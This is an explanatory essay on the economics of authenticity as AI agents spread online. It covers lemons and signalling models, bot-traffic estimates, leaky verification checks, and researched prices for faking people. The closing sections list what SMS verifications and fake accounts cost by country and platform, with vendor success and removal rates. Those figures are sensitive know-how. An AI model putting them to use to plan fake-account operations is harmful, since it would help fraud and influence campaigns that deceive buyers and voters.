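# Will markets price authenticity as AI agents flood online platforms?

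## What would it mean for a market to price authenticity?

A market prices authenticity when buyers pay more for something because a real person stands behind it, or less because nobody can tell whether one does. Online markets have always had fake accounts and false claims, but AI agents have made them cheaper to produce. These agents, which are software that uses an AI model to act online for someone, can now write, post reviews, apply for jobs, chat and shop much as people do, for almost nothing.

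Suppose a small publisher advertises for a cover illustration on a freelance site. Five accounts reply within the hour, all with tidy portfolios, good ratings and a friendly message. One belongs to an illustrator who draws, and another to an illustrator who draws but lets an AI agent answer messages. A third belongs to someone who sells AI-generated images as drawings. The other two belong to a single operator who runs several dozen such profiles and will have software do the job. The publisher would pay $400 for a drawn cover and perhaps $50 for a generated one, but can't reliably tell which it is being offered. What happens to the price, and to the two illustrators who draw?

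The pessimistic answer goes back to economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, including the bad ones that Americans call lemons. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a single price that reflects average quality, the pooled price. That is too little for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers learn to offer less and more decent cars leave the market. On the freelance site, illustrators with rent to pay will give up if covers sell for $120, but the operator with dozens of profiles will stay. Lemon cars had to be manufactured, whereas an operator with an AI model can produce new lemons at will.

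The optimistic answer also starts from the publisher's uncertainty. If the publisher would pay $400 for an illustration it was certain a person had made, but only $120 if it wasn't certain, someone can earn money by providing that certainty. An illustrator could draw on camera, a site could award badges, or a firm could check identities.

### Five things that people call authentic

Certainty about what, though? "Authentic" covers at least five claims, and a check that settles one of them usually leaves the others open.

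| Claim | What a buyer learns if it holds | What the buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A person, not software, is acting at this moment | Whether that person runs forty other accounts |
| Uniqueness | The holder has no second account on the site | The holder's name, and who or what is typing today |
| Known identity | There is a name to complain about or sue | Whether the named person does the work or leaves it to an agent |
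| Human making | The drawing or text came from a person's effort | Whether the seller is that person |
| Honesty | The goods match the description | Whether any human took part |

A reviewer can show a face to a camera, earn a badge as a verified human and then praise a hotel they never visited. Fifty paid reviewers on fifty phones can all be present and unique while lying in their reviews. Conversely, a parts supplier may run its sales desk entirely through an agent that quotes the right price, admits to being software and gets the order out on time. That supplier has a known identity and keeps its word, though no human is present. An anonymous source on a forum may be one real, truthful person, and a hand-painted landscape can carry a false signature.

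The label "verified human" means little until one knows which check the account passed. Buyers may well take "verified" as a promise of honesty, but a face scan shows only that a person was present.

Buyers also differ in which claim they care about. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for wanting a human. A therapy patient wants the attention of someone who chooses to give it, and so needs verification that a person took a meaningful part. Someone buying handmade ceramics pays for origin, and needs a credible account of where the pot came from. A client of a lawyer or an engineer wants somebody who bears the risk if the advice is wrong. The paper's test is whether the human contribution is incidental to the purchase or is what the buyer is paying for. By that test, the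 publisher should not mind that the illustrator's agent answers the messages, since the publisher is buying a drawing. The test is sensible, but it requires sellers to know what each buyer wants.

### Where a price would show

Suppose translators with a verification badge charge $60 a page and those without one charge $40. The $20 gap is an authenticity premium, the extra that buyers pay for something verified as human or genuine over the same thing unverified. Now suppose everyone charged $55 a year earlier, before machine text flooded the site. Verified translators have gained $5 and unverified ones have lost $15, although many of the unverified are still human. The gap alone doesn't show how much is a reward for the verified and how much is a discount on everyone else. The difference matters to honest translators who cannot or will not get verified, because a discount lowers what they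 can charge. Separating the two requires prices from both periods, and most evidence covers only one.

The cost of faking is what a cheat pays to pass a check dishonestly, for example by buying an old account with a good record or hiring a stranger to sit through the video call. If a fake badge costs $8 and adds $20 to the price of every page, the first page more than covers the badge. Others will copy the trick, buyers will notice that badge holders disappoint them, and the $20 premium will disappear. The cost of faking therefore puts a ceiling on what the check is worth. This cost is often easier to observe than the premium, because stolen and fake accounts are sold at listed prices. *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against online fraud, includes a chapter on what accounts cost on the dark web.

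### Rules instead of prices

A site can also set a rule instead of a price. Cara, a portfolio platform for artists, bars AI-generated submissions. The Writers Guild of America West has won contract terms that require disclosure of AI material and limit how far employers can compel writers to use it. Older rules include laws that require a licensed professional to answer for the work. McGurk and Khachaturov describe the floor these laws put under professional incomes as legal, not economic. A site can also cap activity. For example, a job site might allow each applicant five applications a day, which would hurt mass applicants and hardly affect anyone else.

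A price leaves the choice with each buyer, while a ban decides for all of them, including those who would have been content with the $50 cover. Unlike a cap, a price also sorts people by what they can afford. Rules hide the premium that researchers want to measure, because a platform that admits only human work has no unverified work to compare it with. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore treat Cara as early evidence that the market is dividing, not as evidence of a lasting premium.

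Rules also depend on faking being difficult. A ban on generated images works only as well as people can recognise them, and a limit per person doesn't work on a site where one person can open many accounts.

A rule can sometimes create a price by making something scarce. In mid-2025 Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, began blocking AI training crawlers by default for new customers. A year later Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, credited the resulting scarcity with giving publishers the leverage to charge AI companies for content. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The new default cannot explain all of them, because the count starts some two years before it. Cloudflare also sells the blocking tools, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. And the AI companies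 in these deals are paying for access to content, not for proof that a person is present.

### What agents do online, and how much traffic is automated

In 2025, AI systems went from reading the web to doing business on it, as agents could now both find a product and pay for it, according to *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026). The advertising trade site PPC Land describes agents that log into accounts and complete purchases for real shoppers, and that look mechanically just like the attacks security teams have learned to block. Few websites can stop them. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular sites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through and that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months. Agents are also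 reaching payment and account pages, according to *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Many of these agents act under a person's own account or credential, with that person's permission. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that agents act for millions of people, but website operators receive requests through an intermediary and lose sight of the user behind it. In Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang says that agents cannot participate fully in the online economy until someone solves payments and liability. PitchBook estimates that agents handle only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could delegate to them.

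Estimates of how much web traffic is automated vary with who counts and what they count. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) gives the latest figure for all web requests, 35.49% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. TechnologyChecker, a firm that crawls business websites, took the data from Radar, Cloudflare's public traffic tracker. The third-quarter figure is provisional, and part of it reflects a jump of about two percentage points on 24 September. The jump appeared on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and looks more like a change in classification than in behaviour.

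Cloudflare's own headline figure is much higher. Its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) attributes more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites to automation, and in June its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people, with about 57.5% of requests. That figure covers only requests for web pages. After opening a page, a person's browser also fetches images, scripts and fonts, which many crawlers skip, so counting only pages lowers the human share. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* points out that the all-traffic setting on the same dashboard showed about two-thirds of traffic coming from humans, and accuses Prince of making the claim to sell a product that charges crawlers. The charge of lying goes further than the evidence, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Prince did call the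 data "a bit messy". But the blog is right about the numbers, as TechnologyChecker put the bot share at 34.79% in June.

Security firms put the bot share of traffic at about half. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives 53% for 2025, and an executive at HUMAN Security told MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* that about half of the traffic the firm sees is machine-based. Both firms sell defences against bots, and much of their data comes from the places they defend, such as logins and checkouts, where abusive bots gather. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports an estimate from 51Degrees, a device-detection company, that covers only AI bots.

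None of these figures measures deception, and most bots do not impersonate anyone. Search engines index pages, AI companies collect text for training, and one person's question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches, according to a researcher quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*. Training accounted for 47.62% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare classified by purpose in the third quarter, and fetching content at a user's request accounted for 3.66%. HUMAN Security's executive put agents at about 2% of traffic, which is compatible with the firm's figure of 7,851% growth in a year because agents began from almost nothing. Thales, the French group that owns Imperva, classes 40% of traffic as bad bots, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, and the other 13 points of its 53% total are automation that it does not count as hostile.

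Traffic figures can also understate the problem, because a fake reviewer can deceive people with a handful of requests, while a search crawler makes thousands without deceiving anyone. Filters often miss agents that browse like people and count them as human. They also block genuine traffic. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems partly blocked between 7% and 15% of it.

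### Collapse, correction or a split market

There are three competing predictions. The first is collapse, in which checks fail or come too late, buyers stop trusting any account, and the illustrators leave. The reasoning comes from Akerlof. Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity-verification firm Socure, applies a similar warning to agents in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*. He writes that without safeguards trust "wouldn't fade gradually; it would collapse", and that heavy-handed regulation or an internet split into policed enclosures would follow. Ayers has a commercial interest in this warning because Socure sells such safeguards.

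Ayers actually expects something closer to a correction, in which buyers, platforms and verification firms pay for proof and honest trade continues. The model is the "Know Your Customer" rules that made banks verify their clients as money began to cross borders faster. A "Know Your Agent" system would establish what an agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do, and would keep someone accountable for its actions. The system would be only as good as its check on the person or company behind the agent. Cloudflare's account, in which scarcity leads to paid licences, also describes a correction. McGurk and Khachaturov make an academic case for one, drawing on the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni for the conditions under which formal verification bodies appear: a wide gap between what sellers claim and what buyers can confirm, a market large enough to cover the fixed cost of certification,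 and buyers who can coordinate. They think AI brings about all three at once. Coordination is doubtful, because the publisher and the site's other clients don't know each other, and the platform, which is most likely to act for them, has its own interests.

McGurk and Khachaturov predict a split market, with value going to the owners of AI infrastructure, who sell cheap synthetic work in bulk, and to a small group of workers whose verified presence buyers will pay extra for. Competent but unverified workers would lose the scarcity that used to keep their pay up. The prediction comes from a position paper and has not been measured. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge the strongest precedent against it, which is that industrialisation mostly lowered skilled artisans' earnings instead of making their work a luxury. They reply that AI also competes in markets where people buy things for what they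 mean and who made them, which factories largely did not. They concede that even if this is right, the premium could be high for each worker and still support very few of them.

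## When do cheap imitations make a market unravel?

A market can absorb many fakes before honest sellers leave, and how many depends on the sellers' margin. For example, tenants moving from abroad might buy reports on flats they want to rent. A report by someone who has visited the flat is worth $100 to a tenant and costs an honest inspector $70 to supply, including travel and what the inspector could have earned in that time. An operator with an AI agent can produce a convincing report without a visit, but that report is worth nothing to the tenant.

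If a share s of the reports on sale is fake and tenants can't tell which, a report is worth 100(1 − s) dollars on average, and no sensible tenant will pay more. With 10% fakes, the pooled price is $90 and the inspector makes a $20 profit. With 20% fakes the profit is $10, and with 30% it is zero. Above 30%, honest inspectors lose money on every visit, so they stop. Only fakes remain, and the price falls to zero.

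Genuine sellers leave the market once the share of fakes exceeds one minus the ratio of their cost to the product's value. If a genuine inspection is worth $100 and costs the inspector $95 to provide, the inspector leaves once fakes pass 5%. A writer who has finished an e-book can sell another copy at almost no cost and has no reason to withdraw it however many fakes surround it, but may not write another book.

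Inspectors have different costs, which makes the market more fragile. Suppose there are 100 inspectors, with costs spread evenly from $50 to $90. If operators add 21 fake sellers, the inspectors with the highest costs leave, the share of fakes rises, the price drops and a few more inspectors leave. The departures stop at a price of about $74, with 61 inspectors still working. If operators add 22 fake sellers, each departure lowers the price enough to cause another, until no inspector is left. Tenants would notice little before this collapse except a falling price.

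*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this chain, in which the bad drive out the not-so-bad, then the medium, and so on up to the good. In its example, which is starker than the one above, cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, owners offer only the cars they value at less than p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called the paper probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

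Akerlof included in the cost of dishonesty both what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that no longer happens. In the flat market, that lost trade is worth $30 for every report an inspector would have written, and no count of fraud would include it.

Real markets with this problem usually shrink instead of vanishing. Akerlof pointed to a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31% of those over 65 did, although older people need it more. Insurers could not simply raise the price to match the risk, because healthier applicants would have dropped out first. Older people also had less money, so the survey is suggestive at best. In Indian industry, outside investors risked losing their money to swindlers, so finance tended to stay within communities whose members knew one another. Tenants who gave up on the website would probably also turn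 to people they know, such as a cousin or a colleague who already lives in the city.

### When anyone can make more lemons

Akerlof took the proportion of lemons as given, but the number of fake reports depends on the price. If a fake costs $5 to produce and list, including the occasional banned account, operators will keep adding fakes as long as the pooled price stays above $5. The share of fakes will pass the 30% mark long before the price falls that far.

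A low share of fakes today is weak evidence that a market is safe. Operators may not have arrived yet, or something may be slowing them down, such as a platform that deletes accounts quickly or a shortage of tenants to sell to. A better measure is the cost of a fake per sale compared with the price it can get.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as remedies, and online markets have added reputation systems. Whoever vouches for the honest reports can earn up to $30, the difference between the inspector's cost and the value to the tenant. Akerlof also warned that such institutions tend to be large, so power concentrates in them, "with ill consequences of their own".

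### Signals that cost everyone the same

Before AI agents, strangers online often judged one another by effort. A careful cover letter, a long review with photographs or a reply that answered the actual question took time, and people who weren't serious seldom bothered. Economists call such an observable act a signal. It informs others because it is harder for the wrong type of sender to do. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such acts are informative.

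In Spence's example, an employer can't tell apart two groups of workers, one that produces 1 and one that produces 2. Both can buy education, which doesn't raise their output. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't buy y* if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. More productive workers will buy it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly and confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

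Now let education cost both groups y. The bar must be above 1 to keep the first group out and below 1 to let the second group in, so no bar can separate them. The same problem arises when an agent writes cover letters, because it takes the same few seconds for an applicant who wants this job as for one who is applying to four hundred. Spence found that the requirement can survive anyway. If half the workers are of each type, everyone will meet any bar below 0.5, because employers would assume that a worker without the education belonged to the worse group. Employers could likewise go on demanding cover letters for years after the letters stopped helping them tell applicants apart.

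Buyers and employers can still tell people apart when a signal becomes easier to produce, but only if they can ask for more of it. If AI halves the cost for both groups, an employer can separate them again by raising the requirement to between 2 and 4. But a star rating stops at five, and nobody will read a twelve-page cover letter. Spence made a similar point with an example in which education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to tell the groups apart, and three is more than anyone would choose to get.

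In practice, AI probably helps imitators more than people who could do the work anyway. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models this case. The stronger sender saves less by using AI and keeps working by hand, while the weaker one switches to AI and produces something that looks the same. Making imitation harder can stop everyone from sending the same signal, but it won't necessarily separate stronger senders from weaker ones completely. As some imitators drop out, the signal becomes more believable and so worth more to those who remain. The market may settle with a modest, permanent number of fakes.

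Spence used "signal" for traits people can change about themselves and "index" for those they can't, such as age. Being human seems to be an index, but online people can show it only through an image or a login, and software can produce those. In a footnote, Spence allows for an in-between case, a trait that people could change but don't because they would lose more than they gained. Owning a house is such a trait when someone applies for a loan. A check that someone is human can work the same way if cheating it isn't worthwhile.

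A market can unravel this way even if no one poses as human. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI agents that hire other agents from public directories, where each advertises its own skills and none can inspect the others. Unlike a car's owner, who knows what is wrong with it, language models judge their own competence badly, so even an honest advertisement can be wrong. Signalling doesn't solve this, because it depends on sellers knowing their own quality.

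### When people send agents in their place

Every fake so far has come from a cheat. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, describes a market in which nobody cheats and the price falls anyway. Websites sell their visitors' attention to advertisers, but some visitors now send an AI agent to read the page for them. An advertiser values a view by a person at v and a view by an agent at zero. Advertisers know the overall share of agent views, a, but cannot tell which views those are. They therefore pay the average:

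p(a) = v(1 − a)

Suppose v is $5 per thousand views (the CPM). If agents make up 30% of traffic, the price is $3.50. Advertisers then pay $1.50 less than human views are worth and overpay by $3.50 for agent views. Because 70% of views are human, the two errors cancel, so advertisers break even and publishers bear the loss. Readers aren't paid for their attention, so they don't leave when its price falls, as owners of good cars do, but publishers may.

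Readers' choices determine the share of agents, a. A reader who delegates, letting an agent act in their place, gains Δu but bears a private cost c, which includes the bother of setting up the agent and the worry that it will miss something. Readers delegate when c is below Δu, so a = F(Δu), where F(x) is the proportion of readers whose cost is below x. For example, if costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10 per thousand visits and the gain is $6, 60% of readers delegate and the ad price falls to $2.

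Hasan argues that this is too many. A reader who barely prefers delegating gains almost nothing from it, while the publisher loses v and the company that provides the agent earns a profit m. If v is $5 and m is $1, the switch lowers total welfare by about $4 per thousand visits. Total welfare is highest at a = F(Δu − v + m), or 20% with these numbers. A toll of v − m, here $4, makes readers take the loss into account and reduces delegation from 60% to 20%. A government could levy it as a tax, or publishers could jointly demand it from AI companies, which would pass it on to readers.

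The argument holds only if v is greater than m, and Hasan offers no data on either. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends an agent to 2,000 pages in that time brings in one cent a page, from which the AI company must cover its running costs. At $5 per thousand views, an advert earns half a cent a view, so a page with four adverts loses two cents. Either v or m could be larger, depending on the site, and where m is larger the model gives no reason for a toll.

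An agent's view may also be worth more than zero. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that agents do engage with adverts when that helps with their task, as a shopping agent might. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) notes that a person still reads the agent's answer, so an advert could be shown with it, although the companies that make agents have little reason to show a publisher's adverts next to their own. If an agent's view is worth $1, the blended price at 60% agents is $2.60 instead of $2. Hasan lists shopping bots as an extension that would weaken the result.

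### The publisher with only human readers

In the model, a publisher can do nothing, block agents, or charge them a toll for access. Hasan proves that the toll is always the publisher's best option. The best toll for a single publisher rises with the share of agents and with the publisher's share of all traffic, and falls with the cost of collecting it. It doesn't depend on v − m and, by assumption, doesn't change how many people delegate, so it brings the publisher some revenue without reducing the excess delegation.

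The proof depends on an odd assumption. A publisher that blocks every agent, and so has only human readers, must still sell its views at the blended price, because the wider market "cannot perfectly verify this quality". If agents make 60% of a publisher's 1,000 visits, blocking them leaves 400 human views. At $2 per thousand, those views bring in 80 cents, compared with $2 if the publisher does nothing. Meanwhile, the publisher that charges tolls can identify agents well enough to bill them, but still sells their views to advertisers at the same $2 per thousand.

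The assumption also rules out an authenticity premium from the start, since no publisher can ever get more for human views than for the mixture. Hasan justifies it by the state of the market, and it is correct where advertisers can't check whether views are human, but a verification firm would try to make that check possible.

Suppose someone can certify views as human at a cost of k per thousand. A thousand certified views sell for v, while a thousand views from the uncertified mix sell for v(1 − a), where a is the agents' share of traffic. Certification therefore raises the price by va and is profitable when va is greater than k. If v is $5 and k is $0.50, certification is profitable once agents pass 10% of traffic. At 60%, it raises the price by $3.

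The publisher with 400 human readers sells their views for $5 per thousand and earns $2, as much as it earned from the mixture. If it blocks agents and half of the 600 readers who had sent them come back in person, it has 700 views to sell and earns $3.50. To match that, a publisher that only charges tolls would have to net $1.50 from the 600 agents, or $2.50 per thousand agent visits. Which strategy earns more depends on how many readers return and what agents will pay.

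If nobody returns, a publisher with the average mix of visitors earns $2 whether or not it certifies, before the cost of certifying. Only publishers with more human readers than average gain, and the premium they earn comes from publishers full of agents. Advertisers spend the same in total, so verification in this model only moves money between publishers, whereas in the flat market it brings back trade worth $30 a report. Verification would do more good in advertising if low prices were driving publishers out, or if operators were running agents purely to collect ad money.

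### How an option becomes a requirement

As publishers certify human views, agents make up more of the uncertified traffic, and its price falls. If agents are 10% of all traffic, an uncertified view sells for $4.50 before any publisher certifies. The price falls to $4.09 once half of all human views are certified, to $2.37 at 90%, and to $0.41 at 99%. Even a publisher that saw little reason to certify for an extra $0.50 a view at the start eventually has to.

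A market can unravel even where certifying doesn't pay at first. With agents at 5%, the first publisher to certify gains 25 cents and spends 50, so nobody goes first. But if a large ad buyer insisted on certificates and publishers certified 60% of human views, the uncertified price would drop to $4.42. The remaining publishers would then gain 58 cents by certifying, so they would certify too. Each publisher with an all-human audience ends up with $4.50 after costs, down from $4.75 when nobody certified. Similarly, Spence found that when the two groups of workers are equal in size, every worker, including the productive ones, does better if nobody uses education as a signal.

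Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why silence hurts a seller so much. A seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples, and may say anything true about its contents or nothing at all. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

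Economics lecturers at MIT teach this result and Akerlof's as "roughly inverses". In both, the best sellers leave a pool, which lowers the average quality of what remains. Apple sellers leave for a higher price because they can prove their claims, while used-car owners can't and so withdraw from the market.

The disclosure argument assumes that sellers can't lie, that their claims are easy to check, and that only sellers with something to hide stay silent. The last assumption is the least safe online. An inspector may have no certificate because the scheme doesn't cover their country, or because they don't want to hand over a scan of their face. Buyers who reason as Milgrom's do will treat that inspector as a fake. The argument also assumes that buyers care about the same thing. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when customers' tastes differ in certain ways,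 a firm may choose not to disclose its quality even if disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad.

When sellers do disclose, they may disclose too much. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, found that markets disclose more than is good for society, and recommended subsidizing sales without disclosure. Such a subsidy would be surprising for human verification, but it fits the advertising example, in which each publisher spends 50 cents to avoid a 25-cent discount. Jovanovic cautioned that the result seems to depend on sellers being unable to misrepresent their goods. If they can, it is harder to argue for less checking.

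Grossman also considered quality that nobody can check at the time of sale but that shows up later, as when a car breaks down. A full warranty can then replace the proof, and buyers should distrust any seller who offers less. The flat inspector could promise a refund if the flat doesn't match the report. But an operator who plans to abandon the account next week can make the same promise without intending to keep it. The warranty helps tenants tell the two apart only if somebody holds the tenant's $100 until the tenant has moved in.

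### Checks that leak

Any real check lets some agents through. Let e be the share of agents that pass, and suppose that every human passes and gets certified. The certified pool holds 1 − a human views and ea agent views, so a certified view is worth

v(1 − a) / (1 − a + ea)

This is the full $5 if no agents pass and the blended price again if they all do. In between, it depends heavily on how many agents try to pass.

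| Share of agents that pass the check | Value per thousand certified views, agents 60% of traffic | Value per thousand certified views, agents 90% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $4.35 | $2.63 |
| 25% | $3.64 | $1.54 |
| 50% | $2.86 | $0.91 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $0.50 |

A check that stops 90% of agents works well when agents make up 60% of arrivals and poorly when they make up 90%, even though it stops the same share of them in both cases. Vendors often advertise the share of bots they catch, but that figure means little without knowing how many bots tried to get in.

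Checks also wrongly reject some people. If 60% of views come from agents and 10% of those agents pass the check, rejecting one person in ten lowers the certified price only from $4.35 to $4.29 per thousand views. The rejected people lose much more, because their views are grouped with those of the rejected agents and sell for 34 cents per thousand, compared with $2 if there were no check.

The share of agents that pass the check isn't fixed either, because operators who profit from fake views will pay to get through. Suppose passing costs them $3 per thousand views. As long as certified views sell for more than that, more operators will pay to pass, and the price will fall until it reaches $3, when 44% of agents pass. If passing costs $1, all agents pass and the certificate is worthless. The relevant cost is per use. An operator who buys a certified account for $8 and runs 10,000 views through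 it pays 80 cents per thousand, while a limit of 1,000 views per account would raise that to $8.

Some leaks involve no fraud. If a reader verifies an account and then hands it to an agent, the certificate is still valid, but the advertiser gets no human attention. When the check is made only once, at sign-up, e could be close to 1 for delegated visits, no matter how well the check stops criminals.

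### Collapse or correction

In the flat market, a certified inspector stays if the price of a certified report minus the cost of the check is at least $70. If the check costs $5, certified reports must sell for at least $75, so at least three in four must be genuine. As the number of fakes on offer grows, the check must stop a larger share of them to keep that proportion.

| Fakes among all reports offered | Share of fakes the check must stop |
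|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 96.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

At 30% almost any check will do. At 99%, which operators can reach if a fake costs them next to nothing, the check must let through no more than about three fakes in a thousand. Catching fakes is only part of it, though. Correction needs several other things to be true as well:

- The check fits inside the honest seller's margin. At $35 it would keep out every honest inspector, however accurate it was.
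- Passing dishonestly costs more per sale than the certificate adds to the price, which usually requires a limit on how much one certificate can be used for.
- Honest sellers can get certified. Those who can't are worse off than if the check had never existed.
- Buyers see the result before they agree a price, and can pay different prices for certified and uncertified goods. Hasan's publishers with human audiences fail on this point alone.
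- The firm that runs the check loses money when fakes get through. A firm that earns a fee per certificate earns it from fakes too, at least until buyers catch on.
- The check arrives while there are still honest sellers to certify.

The last condition matters because a market that has unraveled doesn't automatically recover. Suppose a perfect check appears after the inspectors have gone. The first inspector to return has to pay for the certificate, travel to the flat, and sell the report to tenants who have seen only fakes and don't yet know what the certificate means. If tenants offer less than $75, that inspector leaves again. Someone would have to cover the losses until tenants learned to trust the certificate, most likely the platform, provided it still had enough tenants to make that worthwhile.

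## What does it cost to fake a person online?

The value of a check depends on how much it costs to fake, and the price of faking one very common check is public. Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, on the theory that every account will then need a phone number, which costs money. Vendors sell the use of a number for long enough to receive the code. If they charge 10 cents, a buyer can tell from a phone-verified account only that somebody thought it was worth 10 cents.

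In 2014, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* described a ten-month study in which researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts. Criminals were using free internet telephone services to avoid the cost that phone verification should have imposed.

### A year of prices

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, the first systematic record of this trade. The index tracks the daily price of a text-message verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms, along with how many verifications vendors have in stock.

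According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic in the spring of 2023 and concentrated on the top ten. To enter the index, a vendor had to publish its prices and stock in a form that software could collect, and its verifications had to be about as good as its rivals'. The *Methodology* mentions five selected vendors, but the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says that the index uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve.

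Between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. A Japanese number cost about 60 times as much as a Russian one.

These are asking prices, and the index weights them by the stock on offer, not by sales, so a large batch of overpriced numbers that nobody buys would raise the average. The biggest operators probably pay less than retail because they can run their own SIM cards, as Dek says state-backed groups often do. Samuel Woolley, who reviewed the paper for *Science*, considered the method sound, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). One vendor objected to the label "gray market" and said its customers include software testers and people protecting their personal data. Some surely are,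 so not every verification in stock will be used to fake a person.

### Why WhatsApp costs more

Prices also differ by platform. Across all countries, a verification averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.12 for Amazon, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.08 for Meta. Meta also owns WhatsApp and Instagram, so its products have both the highest and lowest prices listed.

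Stricter vetting may explain part of the gap, as Jon Roozenbeek, the paper's senior author, suggested to Reuters. WhatsApp said that it screens users by their behaviour as well as their phone number. Demand also matters, because WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to a visible phone number. An operator who wants to pass for a local on those platforms needs a local number, but can use a number from anywhere on Facebook.

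The Cambridge team looked at fake account prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. In the countries about to vote, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers suspect that demand from influence campaigns raised prices. The pattern is consistent with that, but price data can't identify the buyers. At WhatsApp's average price, a 15% rise adds only about $150 to the cost of a thousand accounts.

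Vendors also spread the cost of a SIM card across platforms, since one card can verify accounts on hundreds of them. They recover the cost by selling verifications for popular apps, then sell verifications for other platforms at whatever price they can get. A phone check therefore gives a small marketplace little protection.

An operator pays the same 8 cents whether the check is weak or the vendor has spare numbers, so the price is a poor guide to how hard a platform tries to keep fakes out but a better measure of what it costs to fake a person.

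### From a listed price to a working account

The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because platforms block many virtual numbers, while numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's.

The cost of a usable account is the price divided by the success rate. If both vendors charge the American average of 26 cents, a usable account costs $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. The first vendor is the better buy only if it charges less than about a quarter of the second's price.

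This sum assumes that vendors keep the money when a verification fails. Neither the university's account nor the index's method page gives refund terms. With full refunds, a usable account would cost 26 cents from either vendor, and the only losses from failures would be time and the occasional blocked internet address.

The cost of a fake account also depends on whether it survives removal by the platform. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) priced ready-made accounts in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. They also bought fake likes, comments and followers, identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later how many the platforms had removed. The last column of the table below divides the price of an account by the share that survived.

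| Platform | Price of a ready-made account, euro cents | Removed within five weeks | Cost per surviving account, euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,790 |

Fake X accounts sell for far less than fake TikTok accounts, but X deletes so many of them that the two cost about the same once removals are counted. The figures in the last column are rough, because the accounts in the removal test were being used to sell engagement, and quieter ones might last longer. Those figures don't matter to an operator who needs an account for only an afternoon. On VKontakte, the Russian social network, the fake engagement stayed up even after the accounts behind it were gone.

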